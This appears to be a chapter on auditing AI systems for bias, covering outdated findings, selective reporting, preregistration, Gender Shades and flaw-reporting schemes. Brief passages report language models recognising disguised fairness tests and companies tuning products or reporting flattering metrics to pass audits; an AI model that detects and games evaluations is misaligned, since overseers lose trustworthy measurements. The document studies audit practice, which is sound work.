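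Findings of bias can also become outdated. Gao, Jiang and Yan found a preference for White names in GPT-3.5-turbo but not in any of the later models they tested, so a regulator who relied on results from the older model would have looked for the wrong problem. The salary gap that Born and colleagues found is more likely to last, because it ran in the same direction in recent models from four companies. It is therefore unlikely to be a fault peculiar to one model, though the next generation may not have the same bias.

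A single study can contain some claims that date quickly and others that may last longer. Oxford researchers found that people who asked chatbots about their health often got wrong advice. In early 2026, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose objected that they had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, when ChatGPT had already moved on to GPT-5.2. His objection is fair if someone cites the study for how often today's chatbots are wrong. It has less force against the researchers' explanation, which was mostly about how people asked their questions, because a new model won't make people phrase their questions better. But a newer chatbot might ask for the details they left out, so this finding is also worth retesting.

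Some findings remain valid after a model is replaced. If a company used a biased model to reject applicants in 2024, the audit that exposed it remains evidence of what happened to those people, whatever the company uses now. A study of how models have changed over several generations also remains valid, and it has to include old models. Gabashvili warns against judging a study's quality by how new its model is, because that would discourage researchers from repeating earlier work.

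Researchers don't need to repeat a whole study after every release. Iacono suggests choosing a small set of cases in advance, especially borderline ones and those where a mistake would be most serious, and running them on the new model when the original conclusion might have changed. The researchers would publish the result as a dated supplement and leave the original analysis unchanged. Only three of the 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. A few cases would not be enough for an audit that measures a small average gap, because the sample-size formula also applies to the new model. But if the audit consists of short questions sent through an API, rerunning all of them may cost less than $100.

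## How are audit results reported, and what happens afterwards?

Before publishing an audit, researchers must decide which results to report, how much of their material to release, and whether to name the company and warn it in advance. These choices affect how much readers can trust the findings and how likely the company is to act on them.

### How selective reporting creates false findings

Suppose a hiring model treats everyone equally, and an auditor tests it with 20 different wordings of the same prompt. At the usual threshold, each wording has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant gap by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the auditor has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false finding. If the paper describes only a wording that showed a gap, readers will think the model discriminates.

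Wordings tested on the same applications tend to give similar results, so in practice the chance would be lower than 64 per cent. But auditors can also choose between models, groups and ways of scoring the answers, and each of these choices raises the chance.

Selection also exaggerates real gaps. In the earlier example with 1,570 queries per group, a measured gap had to exceed 3.5 percentage points to be significant. If the true gap is 1 point, any significant result in the right direction will be at least 3.5 times the true gap.

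A researcher can do all this in good faith. If the first few wordings produce refusals or rambling answers, the researcher can easily see them as practice and the wording that "worked" as the experiment.

Preregistration makes this harder. Before collecting any data, researchers file a dated document setting out their hypotheses, main measure and analysis, as Born and colleagues did for the second stage of their salary audit. Vohra and Ravikiran also fixed their main test in advance, and one of their results shows why that matters. When models rated job applicants from 1 to 5, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than otherwise identical applicants with White names. The result was statistically significant on its own (95 per cent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), and the difference was in the same direction for four of the five models.

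One result suggested that AI favoured Black applicants, but it was not statistically significant after correction for 36 planned comparisons, and the researchers reported it that way. A team that chose its main result after seeing the data could have published a paper about it. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran five extra analyses after seeing their main results, but labelled them as additions and kept them separate.

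Preregistration gives less protection in chatbot audits than in medical trials, because a medical trial can't be run quickly and in secret. An auditor could spend less than $100 on a full set of queries, look at the answers, and then register the hypothesis they support. The best check on this is for another team to repeat the audit with new applications.

Auditors can also test many wordings and report all the results. In an invented example, 20 wordings give gaps that average 1 point, with a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings. The standard error of the average is 3/√20, or about 0.7 points, so the audit is compatible with no gap. The largest of the 20 gaps would typically be between 6 and 7 points, so an auditor who reported only that wording would give a very different impression from the same data.

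### The dispute over ChatGPT's politics

Even an honestly reported result can depend on which model the researchers tested and how they asked the question. In August 2023, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues reported in *Public Choice* that ChatGPT had a significant left-wing bias. They used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, each answered on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They had ChatGPT answer it first without a persona and then as a typical supporter of each main party, and repeated the questions 100 times in random order. ChatGPT's answers without a persona resembled those it gave as a Democrat. They reported similar leanings towards Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain.

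Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, objected that the researchers had not tested ChatGPT. The study used text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. When Narayanan and Kapoor put the 62 statements to ChatGPT, it declined to give an opinion on 52 of them when running GPT-4 and on 33 when running GPT-3.5.

The questionnaire has no neutral option, so any model made to answer it will be given a position on the political map. A person who asks ChatGPT about abortion or taxes may instead get a refusal or a summary of both sides. The critics did not show that ChatGPT was neutral, and a chatbot can favour one side in how it summarises an argument. But the study supports only the claim that an older model tended to pick left-leaning answers when forced to choose, which is narrower than its headline.

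The format of a question can greatly change an audit's findings. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their bias tests by mixing applications of different quality, then asked the models what the requests were for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70 per cent of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but they also gave that answer for 74 per cent of decoys that contained no demographic comparison. Asked an open question instead, they called only 2 per cent of the disguised tests fairness tests. A study that used only the list could therefore have overstated how often models recognise disguised audits.

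### Has anyone measured publication bias?

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished. Nobody seems to have measured it in audits of AI systems.

The nearest evidence on unpublished results has limited bearing on audits, because it comes from experiments on whether language models can change people's minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined 12 results and found an average effect close to zero. The researchers checked whether small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that small studies with dull results went unpublished. One statistical test suggested a problem, but another found no sign of missing studies. The researchers concluded that the risk was low, though 12 results are too few to settle the matter.

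The standard tests for publication bias would also work badly on audits. They look for a lopsided pattern in the published results, but hiring audits have reported gaps in both directions. If journals accepted significant gaps in favour of either group and rejected null results, the published studies could look balanced even with most null results missing. A better method would be to take a list of preregistered audits and count how many their authors eventually published, and with what results.

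### What to release and what to hold back

Readers can check an audit much more easily if they have its prompts, outputs and code. The outputs matter most, because a company may withdraw the model. Mosnar and colleagues found with TikTok that nobody can redo the original calculations if the first team did not release what its accounts were shown. Vohra and Ravikiran released their prompts, code and outputs, including the raw answers.

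In de Wynter's review of papers on language models, 68 per cent of those that claimed to beat all earlier results made their work openly available, and 73 per cent specified the model version. Open release became less common between 2023 and 2024.

Auditors also have good reasons to withhold some material. Donated records may reveal a volunteer's health or politics even without a name. A company can train its model on published test questions so that it passes the same audit next time without treating people any better. Auditors can publish enough examples to explain the test and keep the rest for a later audit.

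The case for secrecy is strongest when a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon. Auditors can publish the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate, and send the exact prompts only to developers. Readers then have to trust the result without checking it, unless the auditors let a few independent experts see the prompts.

### Audit cards

A reader who has every prompt and answer from an audit may still not know who paid for it or how long the auditors had. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for this background. It covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also use the form to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limits. The VERSIO-AI checklist, by comparison, mostly covers how researchers ran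 the model.

In one item, auditors are asked to state when the finding will stop applying, for example after further training or a change to the system's components. Most published studies of old models don't give readers this warning.

Staufer and colleagues used the form to score 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, most of them from the developers, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what they had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid. None gave conditions under which its findings would expire. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report that disclosed and justified having no outside review could get full marks for that item.

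Laws and company policies do little to encourage this kind of reporting. Of the 21 that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for information about the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest, and two called for information about access. It is unclear how many auditors have adopted the cards, and adoption would be hard to count because the team allows auditors to put the same information in an ordinary report.

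### Naming the company and giving it notice

Auditors of language models almost always have to name the model, because nobody can repeat the test without knowing which model was tested. Auditors of hiring or hospital software have more choice about whether to name the product. Naming it lets customers protect themselves and puts pressure on its maker. But it also increases the risk of a lawsuit, and it may discourage the hospital or employer that supplied the records from helping again. If an audit covers only one company, readers may also assume that its untested rivals are better.

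*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) studies an audit that named several companies at once, so that if one fixed its product, the others would have a commercial reason to follow.

Advance notice lets a company point out mistakes in the audit and fix a fault before it is publicized. It also gives the company time to suspend the auditor's accounts, threaten to sue, or change the system so that nobody can reproduce the result. Auditors can reduce these risks by saving all the outputs before giving notice and setting a publication date that the company cannot move. They can then print the company's reply beside their findings. A right of reply leaves the auditors' text intact, unlike the redactions that embedded evaluators accept by contract.

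### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known test of whether publicly naming companies works began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* found that existing collections of test photographs mostly showed people with lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker.

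In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The paper lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research, so the audit was not fully independent of Microsoft. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
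|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's product was right about 94 per cent of the faces overall but wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five. Poor photographs from some African parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, which had consistent, high-quality portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. Every South African face that Microsoft's product misclassified belonged to a darker-skinned woman.

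The Gender Shades researchers sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. The *New York Times* reported the findings 52 days later, and the published paper named all three companies. After being sent the paper, IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its product, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three products again on the same photographs. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The next table shows the gap in error rates between the worst-served and best-served groups, in percentage points.

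| Company | Named in the 2018 paper? | Gap in 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The companies had not received the photographs, which made it harder to tune a product to the test, although the paper contained enough information to build a similar set.

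This is good evidence that the audit influenced the companies, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos does not prove that it caused the improvement. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random, and Kairos was not far behind IBM, which the audit had named. However, Amazon and Kairos could read the paper too, and if it prompted them to improve, the comparison understates its effect.

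Someone outside the company should check its fixes, as IBM's case shows. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women in its version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99 per cent.

### Do audits lead to lasting fixes?

*Actionable Auditing* named Amazon in 2019. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon then released an updated product, and that in a later test both Amazon's and Microsoft's gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task the audit had covered. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only the tasks on which they were publicly audited. Gender classification may also be easier than the other tasks, which would produce the same pattern.

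Face recognition for identifying people was still less accurate for some racial groups. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms that match two photographs of a face, and many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Black or Asian people as two White people. IBM also tried to improve its training data by collecting photographs from the website Flickr, but it didn't ask the people in them.

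In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily. Campaigners had cited the audits, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over racial injustice, so the audits were only part of the reason.

Some companies have fixed other products after outside research. The maker of the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs worked with the researchers to reduce the bias. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter dropped an algorithm that cropped photographs for previews, after outsiders and its own staff found that it favoured White faces. The fix was easy because Twitter could show the whole picture instead.

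The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while each later model favoured women or showed no gap. Any significant racial gap in the later models favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. Developers may have been responding to audits, but the change could also have come from general training against stereotypes. The change is also only a partial repair, because a model that now favours a different group still treats applicants unequally.

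Auditors can't make a company act on their findings. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites the criticism that audits document harms people already know about and leave the company to decide what to do. It acknowledges that this applies to its own audit, which was possible only because X had published some of its code. X has made two substantial updates to the public version, in July 2023 and September 2025, although its chief executive said in 2023 that the algorithm changed every 24 to 48 hours. Outsiders therefore can't use the public code to confirm that X has fixed a fault in its live system.

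These are individual cases, and people are more likely to write about an audit that changed something than one a company ignored. The cases show that audits can lead to fixes, but not how often they do.

### Reporting a flaw to the company

Many companies make it hard to report faults in their AI products. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Thirty-six per cent had no established policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, and only 18 per cent mentioned risks specific to AI. The problems companies most often refused to consider were jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

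In 2025 researchers including Longpre, who had led the safe-harbour proposal, suggested a system for reporting flaws, modelled on computer security. People who found a flaw would fill in a standard report, companies would protect those who acted in good faith, and a shared centre would pass each report to every developer affected by the flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement in which the centre's reports would carry tags, so that Meta could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3 and a government agency to those about cybersecurity.

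In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since built a version of the reporting form. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers did not know these systems existed. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models.

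The FLARE-AI reporting program has six required questions and accepts reports of any kind of flaw, so an auditor could use it to report biased salary advice as well as a jailbreak. It produces a report that the user can download or send to several companies, agencies and databases at once. But if the flaw involves sexual images of children, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence, the program directs the user to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

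The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several partners have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI to receive reports, but this does not oblige them to fix anything. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and the team changed confusing questions in response. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or companies to deal with them faster.
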